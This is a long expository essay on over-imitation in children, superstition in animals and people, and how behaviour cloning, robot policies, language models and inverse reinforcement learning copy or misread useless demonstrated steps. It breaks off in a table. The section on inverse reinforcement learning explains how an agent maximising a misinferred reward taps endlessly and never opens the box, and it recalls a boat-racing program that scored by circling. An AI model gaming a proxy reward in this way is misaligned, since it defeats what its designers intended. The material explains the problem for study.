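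Paulus (2012), in *Is It Rational to Assume that Infants Imitate Rationally?*, argues that one-year-olds lack the three abilities this reasoning would require: knowing what the woman was able to do, relating her body to their own and imagining what she would have done with free hands. Even two-and-a-half-year-olds have trouble choosing a tall helper over a short one to reach a high cupboard. This is a good argument against the view that infants reason explicitly. It is weaker against a Bayesian account, which concerns what infants choose and could be right even if a simpler process produces the choices. Even so, one replication of the head-touch result has failed and distraction is a plausible explanation for it, so it is poor support for the idea that people weigh a demonstrator's reasons from infancy. The preschool experiments are better evidence that children weigh those reasons.

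### One habit counted many times

A learner who reasons in this way can still become far too confident if she sees the same person tap twice. If she repeats the earlier calculation starting from 0.71, the probability that the tap is necessary rises to 0.96. She is then treating the second tap as a fresh decision, in which a knowledgeable adult again had only one chance in ten of doing something useless. But suppose one adult in ten always taps this kind of box out of habit, while the rest tap only when they need to. An adult with the habit was certain to tap again, and so was an adult who needed to tap, so the second demonstration doesn't distinguish them and the probability should stay at 0.71.

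Counting repeated taps as separate pieces of evidence can outweigh better evidence. In the running example, the door opens without a tap on the tenth demonstration. Suppose a door that needs the tap would open without it by luck only one time in a thousand, which makes this demonstration strong evidence that the tap is unnecessary. An observer who has counted the nine earlier taps as nine separate pieces of evidence is still more than 99.99 percent sure that the tap is necessary. Another observer assumes that one adult in ten has a habit of tapping, and that such an adult forgets to tap one time in ten. She puts the probability that the tap is necessary at 6 percent, which is below the threshold, so she leaves it out.

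Buchsbaum and colleagues also assume that demonstrations are independent. This doesn't matter in their basic model, where a sequence of actions either fits a hypothesis or doesn't, so repeating a successful sequence changes nothing. In the teaching version, the adult's choice of actions is also evidence, so if a teacher repeated the same three actions out of habit, the model would count each repetition as a new choice.

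Several people can share a habit because they learned it from each other. In *Bayesian Evidence Accumulation on Social Networks* (2018), a mathematical study of agents who learn by watching one another decide, social information counts for less when the agents' observations overlap. In some networks, no known method can properly account for people an agent can't see quickly in every large case. A four-year-old can't be expected to do this, and adults may not try. The students McGuigan and colleagues tested copied steps repeated by one person about as much as the same steps shown by three people, although three people are usually better evidence.

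### Copying that is not a bet

The threshold of 0.1 assumes a single attempt, but most experiments allow more. A learner who can try again after a failure can open the door alone first and add the tap only if the door sticks. She scores 9 if the tap is unnecessary and 7 if it is necessary, so trying the door alone first is better whenever the chance that the tap matters is below 0.5. If she expects to open the box three times, that threshold rises to 0.75, because if the tap proves unnecessary she can skip it on later turns too. Even an observer who puts the chance at 0.71 should then try the door alone first. Under the payoffs in this example, Horner and Whiten's children made a poor bet when they kept using the useless hole on the clear box over three turns.

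Children also copy useless steps when they aren't uncertain. A child who knows that the door opens by itself can only lose 1 by tapping, yet preschoolers have added useless steps to a method that already worked. Hedging also can't explain why children's copying depends on which adult is in the room, or why they correct a puppet that has already rung the bell without the useless steps.

Buchsbaum and colleagues suggest that a child who sees a repeated sequence with no obvious physical result may suspect that it has a social purpose, and weigh that possibility along with the others. They had not tested this idea. A test would need a measure of how much the child minds offending the adult or breaking a custom, and no experiment has provided one. If researchers can choose that value after seeing the results, almost any amount of copying will look like a sensible bet. Király and colleagues found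 the same problem in their first explanation of the head touch.

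## Where a demonstrator's useless steps come from

A learner who treats an adult's tap as evidence has to guess how often adults do useless things, and that depends on why they do them. Psychologists have studied one reason, superstition, far more than the others. The research began with pigeons. Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to show that a useless action comes from a false belief.

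### Pigeons fed by a clock

For *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the behaviourist B. F. Skinner kept eight pigeons at 75 percent of their normal weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. Every 15 seconds a clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the birds developed movements so distinct that two observers counting them could agree perfectly. One turned anticlockwise two or three times between feeds, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

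Skinner argued that a bird tends to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when food arrived. If the next food comes soon, it will probably arrive while the bird is repeating the movement, which strengthens the movement further. He compared the birds to card players with rituals for changing their luck, and to a bowler who twists his arm and shoulder after releasing the ball.

Skinner slowed the clock that delivered one pigeon's food to once a minute, and over many hours the bird's head movement grew into a hop from the right foot to the left. When he stopped the clock, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it almost stopped. The hop returned when he restarted the clock. But after he stopped and restarted it again, the bird walked about the cage instead and never went back to hopping. This fits his idea that the movement a bird learns is a matter of chance.

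Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and kept much better records. They fed four pigeons every 12 seconds in some sessions and at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds in others. Simmelhag watched the birds and pressed a button for each of 16 kinds of behaviour, recording what a bird was doing in every second after food.

Just after food, the birds turned in circles, flapped their wings or stepped sideways along the wall, and these activities varied from bird to bird. As the next food came due, all four eventually came to peck at the wall around the hopper.

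How the pecking developed is the strongest evidence against Skinner's explanation. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the hopper opening, so food most often followed this behaviour. On Skinner's account it should have become stronger, but it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird, which had never pecked before, made the change between its seventh and eighth sessions.

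Staddon and Simmelhag thought the pecking had more in common with the salivation of Pavlov's dogs when food was due. Pigeons peck at grain, and these pigeons came to peck when grain was about to arrive. The two researchers compared the early activities to the heavy drinking of rats that receive food at intervals, and suspected that Skinner had sometimes been watching such activities. They also admitted that their explanation had gaps, since one bird had kept its head in the hopper until they changed its feeding schedule, and other laboratories had seen birds persist in movements other than pecking.

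Later work has mostly gone against Skinner. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) describes nine experiments by William Timberlake and Gary Lucas. Nearly all their pigeons turned away from the hopper after eating, came back partway through the interval, and then stepped, bobbed their heads or pressed their breasts against the wall. In one experiment, a bird got no food if it was near the hopper in the last three seconds. The birds still tended to behave much the same way at the wall, although they could no longer be rewarded for it by coincidence.

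Some evidence supports Skinner. In *Superstitious key pecking after three peck-produced reinforcements*, Neuringer (1970) rewarded pigeons for their first three pecks at a key, then gave them free food for about 50 sessions, and they pecked throughout. But Ingvarsson and Fernandez point out that in many similar experiments pecking fell, often to almost nothing, once the food was free. Several of these experiments, including Neuringer's, also used lights, and a light that regularly comes on before food can be enough to make a pigeon peck. And according to Inside Science, Peter Killeen reported in 1977 that pigeons could tell whether they had caused an event about as well as people could.

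Most of what Skinner saw was probably feeding behaviour triggered by the timing of the food. An observer who concluded that the pigeon believed its turning produced the food would be reading too much into the movement.

### People who earn points for nothing

Ono (1987), in *Superstitious behavior in humans*, put 20 undergraduates, one at a time, in front of three large levers and a points counter. The counter added a point, with a red lamp and a buzzer, every 30 or 60 seconds, regularly for some students and irregularly for others. The levers did nothing, and Ono did not ask the students to do anything in particular. Three of the 20 developed persistent superstitious behaviour.

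Ingvarsson and Fernandez conclude that, even if coincidence produced these superstitions, it doesn't do so very often. They also suggest that people may notice one or two coincidences, make up a rule to explain them, and then follow it. This would be a problem for Skinner's theory, but it is closer to the ordinary sense of superstition, in which a person has a false idea about what works.

An older experiment more closely resembles the tap on the box. Catania and Cutts (1963), in *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, gave people two buttons. Pressing the first earned a reward about every 30 seconds, and pressing the second never did. Most people pressed both, because they often pressed the second shortly before a rewarded press on the first. When the researchers added a delay between pressing the second button and earning a reward from the first, people stopped pressing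 the second. A demonstrator who taps a box and then opens it is in the same position as these people before the delay. She earns ten points after every tap, and she will not discover that the tap is useless unless she leaves it out.

People can also pick up a superstition by watching someone else. In 1989, Higgins, Morris and Johnson told three preschool children that their actions earned rewards, but rewards arrived about every 15 seconds during some periods, whatever the children did, and never during others. Two of the three kept responding in the rewarded periods for more than 20 sessions. The researchers filmed one child and showed the film to five others before their first session. Only two of these five kept responding for more than 15 sessions, but ten children who had neither heard the instructions nor seen the film mostly did nothing. The numbers are tiny, but the study suggests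 that a demonstrator's superstition may itself have come from a demonstration. It did not show over-imitation, because the children could not see that the action was useless.

Benvenuti, de Toledo and colleagues (2018), in *Behavior and illusions*, tested whether useless actions persist when passed along a chain of people. Participants could click a coloured rectangle on a screen. Points arrived at intervals while it was one colour and never while it was another, whether or not the participant clicked. Ten people worked alone for three sessions. Another 28 formed four chains, in which each person watched the one before and then took over. The first person in every chain was an actor who clicked only while points were coming.

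People in the chains clicked more than those working alone. In the two chains where the colours kept their meaning, everyone except the last person in one chain copied the actor by clicking only in the colour in which points arrived. In the other two chains, the colours swapped meaning with each new person, and people clicked in both colours. Among those working alone, the median clicking rate fell by about a third over the three sessions. The chains may have preserved the useless clicking partly because each newcomer had only a few minutes to discover that it did nothing. The groups also differed in session length and in how often points arrived, as Benvenuti and colleagues acknowledge, so the size of the difference in clicking is uncertain.

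The people working alone also rated how much control they had, from 0 to 10. The median rating fell from 5 after the first session to 0 after the second, but some people who gave a 0 kept clicking. One whose rating fell from 10 to 0 still clicked about half as fast in the third session as in the second. Another, who gave a 0 after the second session, clicked nearly three times as fast in the third. They may have been bored or trying something new, but they no longer claimed that the clicks worked. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* (2026) treats superstitions as primarily private beliefs, which people can hold without acting on them at any given moment.

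### When a false alarm is cheap

Acting on a false association can be a good policy if the action is cheap and missing a real association is expensive. Foster and Kokko (2008), in *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour*, modelled how natural selection would treat an animal that responds to one event as a sign of another. Suppose a mouse hears grass rustle. Let p be the probability that a cat is behind the rustle, b the benefit of running if there is a cat, and c the cost of running. Selection favours running when

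p × b > c

If running loses a mouse 1 point and escaping a cat gains it 50, the mouse should run whenever the chance of a cat is above 2 percent. When the chance is 3 percent, a mouse that always runs will run needlessly 97 times in 100, but it still does better on average than one that never runs. For the tap on the box, the inequality gives the same 10 percent threshold as before.

Foster and Kokko also considered several events at once and found conditions in which selection favours responding to an event that never has the feared cause. Suppose the mouse cannot tell rustling grass, which a cat causes 6 times in 100, from rustling leaves overhead, which a cat never causes. If it hears both equally often, the chance that a cat caused any given rustle is 3 percent, so it should run from both.

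The psychologist Bruce Hood told The Independent that the model "says nothing about the psychology of superstitious belief". He is right, since the mouse need not believe anything about cats. The model explains why useless responses can survive, but an observer cannot use it to work out what a particular demonstrator thinks.

Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, use a gamble to separate distorted beliefs from mistaken choices. One time in a hundred the player wins 10,000 dollars, and otherwise he loses one dollar. A player with correct beliefs about the odds should accept, because the gamble is worth about 99 dollars on average, even though he will nearly always lose. In their experiment, unequal costs changed people's choices, while a prompt meant to make people suspect a hidden agent had no detectable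 effect. When people could see one another's choices, some groups settled on the wrong option, but only when neither the costs nor a bias favoured one option over the other.

A demonstrator who taps "just in case" resembles this gambler. She thinks the tap is probably useless, and she may be right about how likely it is to matter. She isn't superstitious, even though she taps nine times out of ten, just as a believer might.

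### Cargo cults

Writers on imitation often cite the cargo cults of Melanesia as superstitious copying on a large scale, and Hoehl and colleagues open their review with them. In their account, islanders who had seen manufactured goods arrive with European colonists built wooden planes and radio stations and drilled with wooden bayonets, hoping their ancestors would send them goods too. Hoehl and colleagues add that the islanders copied selectively, choosing actions that they associated with the arrival of cargo and whose purpose they could not see.

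Even on this account, the islanders were copying an opaque process, not over-imitating, because they couldn't see how factories and shipping worked. Anthropologists also dispute how far these movements were failed attempts at technology, and many interpret them as religious or political responses to colonial rule. An appeal to ancestors is closer to prayer than to engineering, and doesn't necessarily involve a mistake about radio masts. The colonists' drills trained soldiers, and were useless only if an observer took their goal to be the arrival of goods.

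### Useless steps without a false belief

Habit is probably the most common source of useless steps, many of which have nothing to do with superstition. A driver who has moved from a manual car to an automatic may stamp on the floor where the clutch used to be. She doesn't think this helps, so telling her that it doesn't won't stop her from doing it again.

A bodily constraint can also add a step. A cook with a weak wrist rests a heavy pan of soup on the counter between lifting it off the hob and pouring. The pause doesn't improve the soup, but she would drop the pan without it. A helper with strong wrists has no reason to pause, but a robot arm with a similar limit does.

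A convention is a step that people perform because it is the accepted way. Presenting a business card with both hands doesn't move the card any better than using one, but it shows respect, and a helper who uses one hand may offend. Children seem alert to such steps, since they correct a puppet that leaves one out.

A demonstrator may also exaggerate for a learner. A parent teaching a child to tie her laces makes the loops huge, pauses between movements and pulls the bow undone to start again. When alone, the parent ties a small bow quickly, and hopes that the child will eventually do the same. The tap in over-imitation experiments is similar, because the experimenter performs it only for the child to see. She knows that the tap is useless and doesn't want anyone to copy it, but a four-year-old is unlikely to guess that.

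Finally, some useless steps are mistakes. Someone recording how to make tea opens the wrong cupboard, closes it and finds the cups in the next one. Mistakes tend to vary from one attempt to the next, so a tap that appears in nine of ten demonstrations is unlikely to be one. With only one or two recorded attempts, mistakes can't be identified this way.

The table applies two tests to each source. Both assume that the step does nothing, but a demonstrator or an observer can be wrong about that. In processing bitter cassava, for example, a step that looks pointless removes poison.

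| Source of the step | Would the demonstrator drop it on learning that it does nothing? | Would the demonstrator want a helper to copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Superstition | Usually, if she accepts the evidence | Yes, until she learns the truth |
| Precaution ("just in case") | Yes, once she is sure enough | Yes, while she is unsure and the step is cheap |
| Habit | Not reliably, since she may know already | No |
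| Bodily constraint | No, because her body still needs it | No, unless the helper has the same limit |
| Convention | No, because the physical effect was never the point | Usually, if the custom applies to the helper |
| Exaggeration for a learner | She knows already, and drops it when not teaching | No, unless the helper is teaching someone |
| Plain error | Yes, though she may slip again | No |

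## Machines that copy actions directly

Behaviour cloning treats superstitions, habits and customs alike, because the records contain the tap on the box and not the reason for it. Training adjusts the policy to make the demonstrator's recorded actions as probable as possible. It looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ log π(a | s)

The sum runs over every recorded situation s and the action a the demonstrator took in it, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to that action. The logarithm turns a long product of probabilities into a sum. It also heavily penalizes a policy that gives a tiny probability to something the demonstrator did.

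In the running example, the demonstrator faced an untouched box ten times, tapped it nine times and opened it directly once. If the policy taps with probability p, those ten choices contribute 9 log p + log(1 − p) to the log-likelihood. This is −6.93 when p is 0.5, −4.70 when p is 0.99 and −3.25, its maximum, when p is 0.9. After a tap the demonstrator always opened the door, so the policy learns to do that every time. The policy therefore taps in nine attempts out of ten and scores 8.1 on average, when it could have scored 9. The log-likelihood includes neither the points nor whether the door opened.

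The figure of nine in ten also depends on design details unrelated to whether the tap is useful. A tap leaves no mark, so a policy whose only input is the current camera image has the same input before and after it. Across the ten recordings, the image of the closed box appears 19 times, followed by a tap 9 times and by an opening 10 times. The figure also depends on whether the policy samples actions according to their probabilities or always takes the most probable one.

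| Does the input record the tap? | How the policy chooses | Attempts that include a tap | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | At random, by probability | 90% | 8.1 |
| Yes | Most probable action | 100% | 8 |
| No | At random, by probability | 47%, some with several taps | 8.1 |
| No | Most probable action | 0% | 9 |

The clone in the last row gets the best score by luck. If the demonstrator had tapped twice in each of the nine recordings, they would have responded to the closed box with 18 taps and 10 openings. A clone of the same design would then tap forever and never open the door.

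### Where the comparison with children fails

A child and a behavioral clone can both copy the tap, and the number of demonstrations that include it can affect whether they do. But Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) suggest in *Imitation versus Innovation* that children's imitation depends on their grasp of goals and causes from an early age.

Behaviour cloning can reproduce a tap without a belief that tapping helps open the door or a rule that people ought to tap. After nine demonstrations with the tap, a tenth without it lowers the clone's chance of tapping from 100 to 90 percent, whether or not the door opens.

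In experiments, children copied deliberate actions more than accidents, but a clone will copy an accidental knock of the elbow as often as it occurs in the recorded demonstrations. Children also copied less when a gap separated the adult's useless action from the part that held the prize, whereas a clone would learn to tap the table beside the box as readily as the lid.

All this concerns the training objective, and a trained network may contain more than the objective requires. Engineers now often start from a large model trained on images and text, which may already have learned a good deal about lids and doors. Further training on the ten recordings would still push such a model towards tapping, because leaving out the tap lowers the sum.

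### Pauses that freeze a robot

Pauses are one of the most common useless steps in robot data. People who steer a robot by remote control stop to judge distances or to plan a difficult grasp. *MoMaGen* (2025) reports that depth is hard to perceive in a simulated scene, so operators often hesitate with the gripper almost still before they touch an object. The operator needs this time to look, but a robot that computes its next movement in a fraction of a second does not.

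Suppose an operator stops for one second before a grasp, and the system records 50 actions a second. The recording then contains 50 instances of staying still in nearly the same situation, followed by one movement. A policy whose only input is the current situation will give staying still a probability of about 98 percent. If it samples actions from these probabilities, it will pause for about a second on average, as the operator did, but if it always takes the most probable action, it will never move again. Short inputs are common. Of the two policies trained for *MoMaGen*, one took two time steps as input and the other took only the current one.

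Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, measured how often robots get stuck. They trained a policy on nine simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting fruit in a bowl or a plate on a rack, with 214 to 616 human demonstrations per task. Of the failed attempts, 84.9 percent contained a spell in which the robot almost stopped moving. The predicted actions varied about a sixth as much during these spells as at other times, so the robot was not switching rapidly between different movements. The policy kept predicting the same tiny movement, much as one would expect from the arithmetic above.

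The usual remedy is to delete the pauses before training. The rule in *MoMaGen* discards any stretch of five time steps over which every joint's position changed by less than 0.001. Chen and colleagues also deleted small actions, but they made a second change at the same time. Their policy predicts a sequence of future movements, and they had the robot carry out 40 of these instead of 20 before it took in new camera images, which can carry it past the end of a pause. Spells of idling then appeared in only 3.5 percent of failures, but this figure does not show how much deleting small actions achieved by itself.

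Filtering small movements out of the training data often lowered the overall success rate, even after extensive tuning. Chen and colleagues suggest that small movements tend to occur where a task needs precision, so a filter removes careful adjustments along with the hesitations. Their own method leaves the data unchanged. When the robot idles, the program nudges its arms back towards their starting position and then lets the policy continue. This raised success in the simulated tasks by an average of 4.4 percentage points. The gain was 15 to 35 points when a real three-fingered hand had to plug in a connector, though with only 20 trials for each method.

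The connector task also shows that a robot can freeze without having copied pauses from its training data. The demonstrations contained no pauses, because they came from a program that had learned the task by reinforcement learning in simulation, yet idling occurred in 90 percent of the failures. Chen and colleagues attribute the idling to differences between the simulation and the real hand. Some of the idling in the simulated tasks may also have had causes other than copying, and executing longer sequences would have reduced it whatever the cause.

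*The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) compares the pauses of operators and policies more directly. On a nut-placing task, four operators had pause rates of 2, 5, 5 and 11 percent over 50 demonstrations each, while policies had pause rates of 7 percent under one condition and 11 percent under another. The comparison is rough because the policies' figures include failed attempts and the operators' figures stop at the first success. Still, these policies paused about as much as people did and kept moving most of the time.

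### The right action on the wrong cue

A clone can also go wrong by leaving out a step that matters. This happens when the policy bases an action on something that merely accompanied it in the records, an error called causal confusion. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine illustrated it in 2019 with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. If the dashboard is in view, a policy can predict braking very well from the light alone. But when the policy is driving, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so the policy has no cue to start braking for a pedestrian. Giving the policy more information can therefore make it drive worse. Their remedy was to intervene by testing policies that rely on different cues to see which ones work.

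Suppose that each tap in the running example leaves a fingerprint on the lid. In nine recordings the demonstrator opens the door when a fingerprint is there, so a clone may learn to open the door whenever it sees one. It would then go straight to the door on a box that somebody else has touched. This avoids losing a point if the tap is useless, but if the tap releases a catch, the robot would pull at a locked door.

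*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes nearly this case in robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In one task the robot packs a fast-food order. Every training episode began with two burgers on the table, and the operator always packed one before the fries, so a single remaining burger always meant that the fries came next. When the researchers varied the scene, the models skipped the burger and went directly for the fries. In another test they replaced a red apple with a red block, and the models tended to act on the colour, although one was partly robust to this.

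Starting from a large pretrained model has apparently not removed the problem. *What Matters, When?* (2026) reviews work in which irrelevant objects in view misled both pretrained policies and those trained from scratch. To steer policies towards the right parts of the image, *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked during a task, and an earlier method called OREO randomly hides whole objects during training so that the policy cannot rely on any single one. These methods affect which cues a policy relies on, not which actions it copies. A demonstrator who needlessly taps a lid presumably looks at it, so using her gaze would not stop the policy from copying the tap.

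### What language models copy

The first stage of training a language model is behaviour cloning on text. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. "Imitation" seems a better word for this than "emulation", because training scores the model on predicting the writer's next token, not on achieving what the writer wanted. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024), a survey, suggests instead that it may be closer to emulation than to true imitation, because the model lacks the social setting in which a child learns.

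A trained model can also copy behaviour from its prompt. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) gave models 30 rounds of a person's decisions about the lowest price to accept in an auction and asked for the next 30. The models had kept to a narrow range of prices without this record, but with it their prices varied almost as much as people's, and the record could outweigh guidance from the theory of optimal prices. Because the task told the models to imitate, the result shows that they can reproduce human noise on request, but it is little evidence of whether they do so unasked.

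Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested whether language models copy people's choices without being asked to. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, two models from 2024, about two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one study they also told the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Anyone who cared only about the amount would make the same choices, so these choices are not evidence that people liked Tenits more. The models still leaned towards the currency that people had chosen.

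The models did copy less when copying meant giving up more money. In a companion study, people actually favoured one currency, taking 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas, and the models followed them. Given a choice between a lottery worth 10 on average and a fixed sum in one of the currencies, the models showed the weakest preference for the favoured currency when the fixed sum was only 5.

Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave the models scientific papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The papers described it as a bias, yet the stronger the loss aversion a paper reported, the more the models showed when they accepted or rejected bets. The researchers warn that papers about human biases could spread those biases to machines in this way. The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided,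 which left them little to go on except the participants' behaviour.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, gave language models something close to an over-imitation task. Two established agents and a newcomer discussed difficult multiple-choice questions. The established agents followed an arbitrary rule, such as including a lightning symbol in every message, and replied "No response" when the newcomer broke it. Nobody told the newcomer the rule. It mostly observed at first but took part more and more over 50 questions. Seeing the other agents' reasoning improved its answers, so it stood to gain from working out the rule.

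Memory of earlier discussions was not enough for the newcomer to follow the rule. The researchers therefore had another model, sometimes a stronger one, study the transcripts and edit the newcomer's messages to fit. They also gave established agents personal habits, such as using a star symbol, that the group did not enforce. The models that followed the true rule most often also copied the most habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. Versions that compared accepted messages with rejected ones copied the habits somewhat less.

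In principle the evidence could separate a rule from a habit, because both established agents followed the rule and a newcomer without the habit still got an answer. A newcomer that cannot tell which symbol is the password might still sensibly copy everything, since an extra star does almost no harm. But some versions also wrote down the rule they had inferred, and these descriptions suggest that they were not just being cautious. In one example the true rule was to include the lightning symbol, but the description required every response to contain the lightning symbol, the star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". Many of the children who copied a useless step said they did not know why they would do it, while the models' written rules required the useless steps.

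Another experiment put newcomers at a disadvantage if they copied. They had to keep their replies under 200 words, but the habits in this experiment were long, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. Accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply, by more than half for Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model that did the editing. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying despite the penalty, unlike children, who copy less when it puts them at a disadvantage. But the fall in accuracy is indirect evidence, since transcripts full of sonnets would also make a lightning symbol harder to spot. Children are not reliably selective either, as the experiment with the two-compartment box showed.

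The prompt for one of the editing methods was to make the newcomer's message consistent with the patterns in the transcripts, which is close to an instruction to copy. The paper's detailed comparison of editing models also covers modest ones, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano, so it is unclear how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

### Imitation and innovation

Yiu and colleagues proposed in 2023 that large language models are best understood as cultural technologies, like writing or libraries, rather than as individual minds. On this view, a model imitates by passing on what people have already worked out. Yiu and colleagues expected models trained on text to be poor at innovation, which means finding something new through contact with the world.

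Researchers asked children, adults and language models how to solve a problem without the usual tool, such as holding a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. The options were a coffee lid, which people associate with the sleeve; a plant pot, which would protect the hand; and a succulent, which would be useless. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85 percent of the time and adults 96 percent. The models did almost as well as people when asked only which object goes best with the sleeve, but much worse on the problem itself. Psyche's *New experiments show that very young children are better at solving creative puzzles than AI models* reports that the weakest model chose correctly about 8 percent of the time, and Big Think's *Young children trounce large language models in a simple problem-solving task* reports 76 percent for the best, GPT-4.

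In related work, four-year-olds experimented with a machine that lit up when they put certain blocks on it, and worked out which blocks mattered. Language models given written descriptions of the children's trials struggled to find the pattern, as did programs trained by behaviour cloning.

These results are weak evidence about current language models, because GPT-4 was already within ten points of the children and the models tested are several generations old. Developers also now train models extensively by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, which rewards solutions that work whether or not a person has written them down. Yiu and colleagues' description fits the first stage of training better than the finished model. But the 2026 studies of imaginary currencies and hidden rules support their view of imitation, since models still copied choices and habits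 irrelevant to the problem.

The evidence is stronger for robots. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine leading models could watch a video of a person doing a task and then do it in scenes that differed more and more from the video. Performance held steady when the researchers moved the objects or swapped them for others of the same kind, but collapsed when the robot had to serve the same purpose with a different kind of object, for example by filling a cup from a tap when the person had used a teapot. A person would easily make that substitution. On tasks absent from training, no model succeeded more than 13 percent of the time, although ten extra pairs of human and robot demonstrations improved the results considerably.

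## Machines that infer goals from actions

A program that infers what the demonstrator wants could, unlike a clone, leave out the tap and open the box in its own way. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, gave another reason to infer rewards. As quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wrote that a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly than a policy does.

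### Fitting a reward to ten demonstrations

To get from actions to goals, the program needs an assumption about how the demonstrator's goals lead to her actions. If it assumes that she always picks the best option, it can explain the ten records only by supposing that tapping first and opening directly are worth exactly the same to her, since she did both. Most methods instead assume that she picks better options more often, but not always. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote this as

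P(sequence) = e^(reward of the sequence) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^(reward) over all the sequences she could have chosen, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two sequences with the same reward are equally likely, and each extra point makes a sequence about 2.7 times as likely. Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads its bets. The formula gives the most even distribution that still matches the demonstrator's average behaviour, so the model adds no preferences that the data don't call for.

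Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 counts, such as the miles of motorway and the number of hard left turns, and gave each count a weight. The program adjusted the weights until its predicted routes had the same average counts as the drivers' routes. On trips not used in training, its most likely route shared 79 percent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72 percent for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. The original formula handles random outcomes only approximately. A later version, maximum causal entropy, handles them properly. Gleave and Toyer (2022) called it the most popular form of the method in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

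In the running example there is only one thing to count, which is taps. Suppose the program knows that an open box is worth 10 and that each step costs 1, and wants to find v, the value the demonstrator puts on a tap. Opening directly is worth 9 to her, and tapping first is worth 8 + v. If v is 0, the formula gives tapping a 27 percent chance, far below the nine in ten on record. If v is 2, the chance is 73 percent. The two match when e^(8 + v) is nine times e^9, which happens when

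v = 1 + ln 9 ≈ 3.2

Of the 3.2 in reward, 1 offsets the penalty for the step, and the remaining 2.2 makes tapping nine times as likely as not tapping. The program has inferred that the demonstrator values tapping boxes for its own sake.

### Paid by the tap

This conclusion does little harm if the program draws its own actions from the fitted formula, because it then taps nine times in ten, as a clone would. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when the purpose is imitation, the inferred preferences don't have to be the demonstrator's real ones. A program meant to find out what she wants does need to infer her real preferences.

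The inferred reward causes trouble when engineers train a second program to collect as much of it as possible. The program now gains 3.2 and loses 1 for each tap, a net gain of 2.2. If an attempt may last 20 steps, the best plan is to tap 19 times and open the door on the last step. That scores about 51 on the inferred reward, while tapping once and opening scores about 11. On the real scale, where taps earn nothing, the 19-tap plan scores −10. With no limit on steps, the program would never open the box. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a real program that behaved similarly. It was supposed to learn the boat-racing game CoastRunners, but it scored highly by crashing round in circles and didn't finish the course. In that case, people had written the faulty reward by hand.

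The endless tapping depends partly on an assumption the program's designers made, perhaps without noticing, that every tap is worth the same. The ten records fit just as well if the demonstrator gets nothing from the tap itself and an extra 3.2 from opening a box she has tapped, and a machine with that reward would tap once and open the door. If she could only tap once, no number of records would distinguish the two rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general rule that behaviour fixes a reward function only up to a "potential", meaning that adding a bonus for entering a situation and removing it on leaving doesn't change the demonstrator's choices. Watching her in several environments can reduce this ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof that if the environments differ enough, the inferred reward will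 carry over to new ones even when the data don't determine it completely.

The designers also assumed that she had only two options. If she could have tapped as often as she liked before opening the door, then she turned down a second tap nine times, which someone who loved tapping wouldn't do. Fitting the formula to all these options gives each tap a value of only about 0.25. That is less than the penalty for a tap, so a machine with this reward would go straight to the door. But the fit is poor, since it gives exactly one tap a 25 percent chance, and she tapped exactly once in 90 percent of the records. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) deals with mistakes about which options a person had, and Skalse and Abate report that in some cases the results can be catastrophic. Ziebart and colleagues also had to decide which options to include. They limited their taxi model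 to a set of reasonably good routes, partly because this left out much of the driving in circles.

### A false belief that fits just as well

So far the program has assumed that the demonstrator knows how the box works. Suppose instead that she gets no reward from tapping itself, but thinks that an untapped box may not open. Let q be the probability she assigns to an untapped box opening. If she taps first, she expects a net reward of 8. If she doesn't, she expects 10q − 1, because she loses 1 for the step whether or not the door opens. She will tap nine times in ten if the first value exceeds the second by ln 9, so q is about 0.68.

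This demonstrator taps as often as the one who enjoys tapping, so the ten records are equally likely under both explanations. A machine would tap for as long as it could if it inferred that the demonstrator enjoys tapping, but would not tap at all if it inferred the other explanation.

There are many explanations in between. For any belief q, the value of a tap that fits the data is 10q − 6.8.

| Her belief that the box opens without a tap | Value of a tap that fits the records | Best plan for a machine that knows the box always opens |
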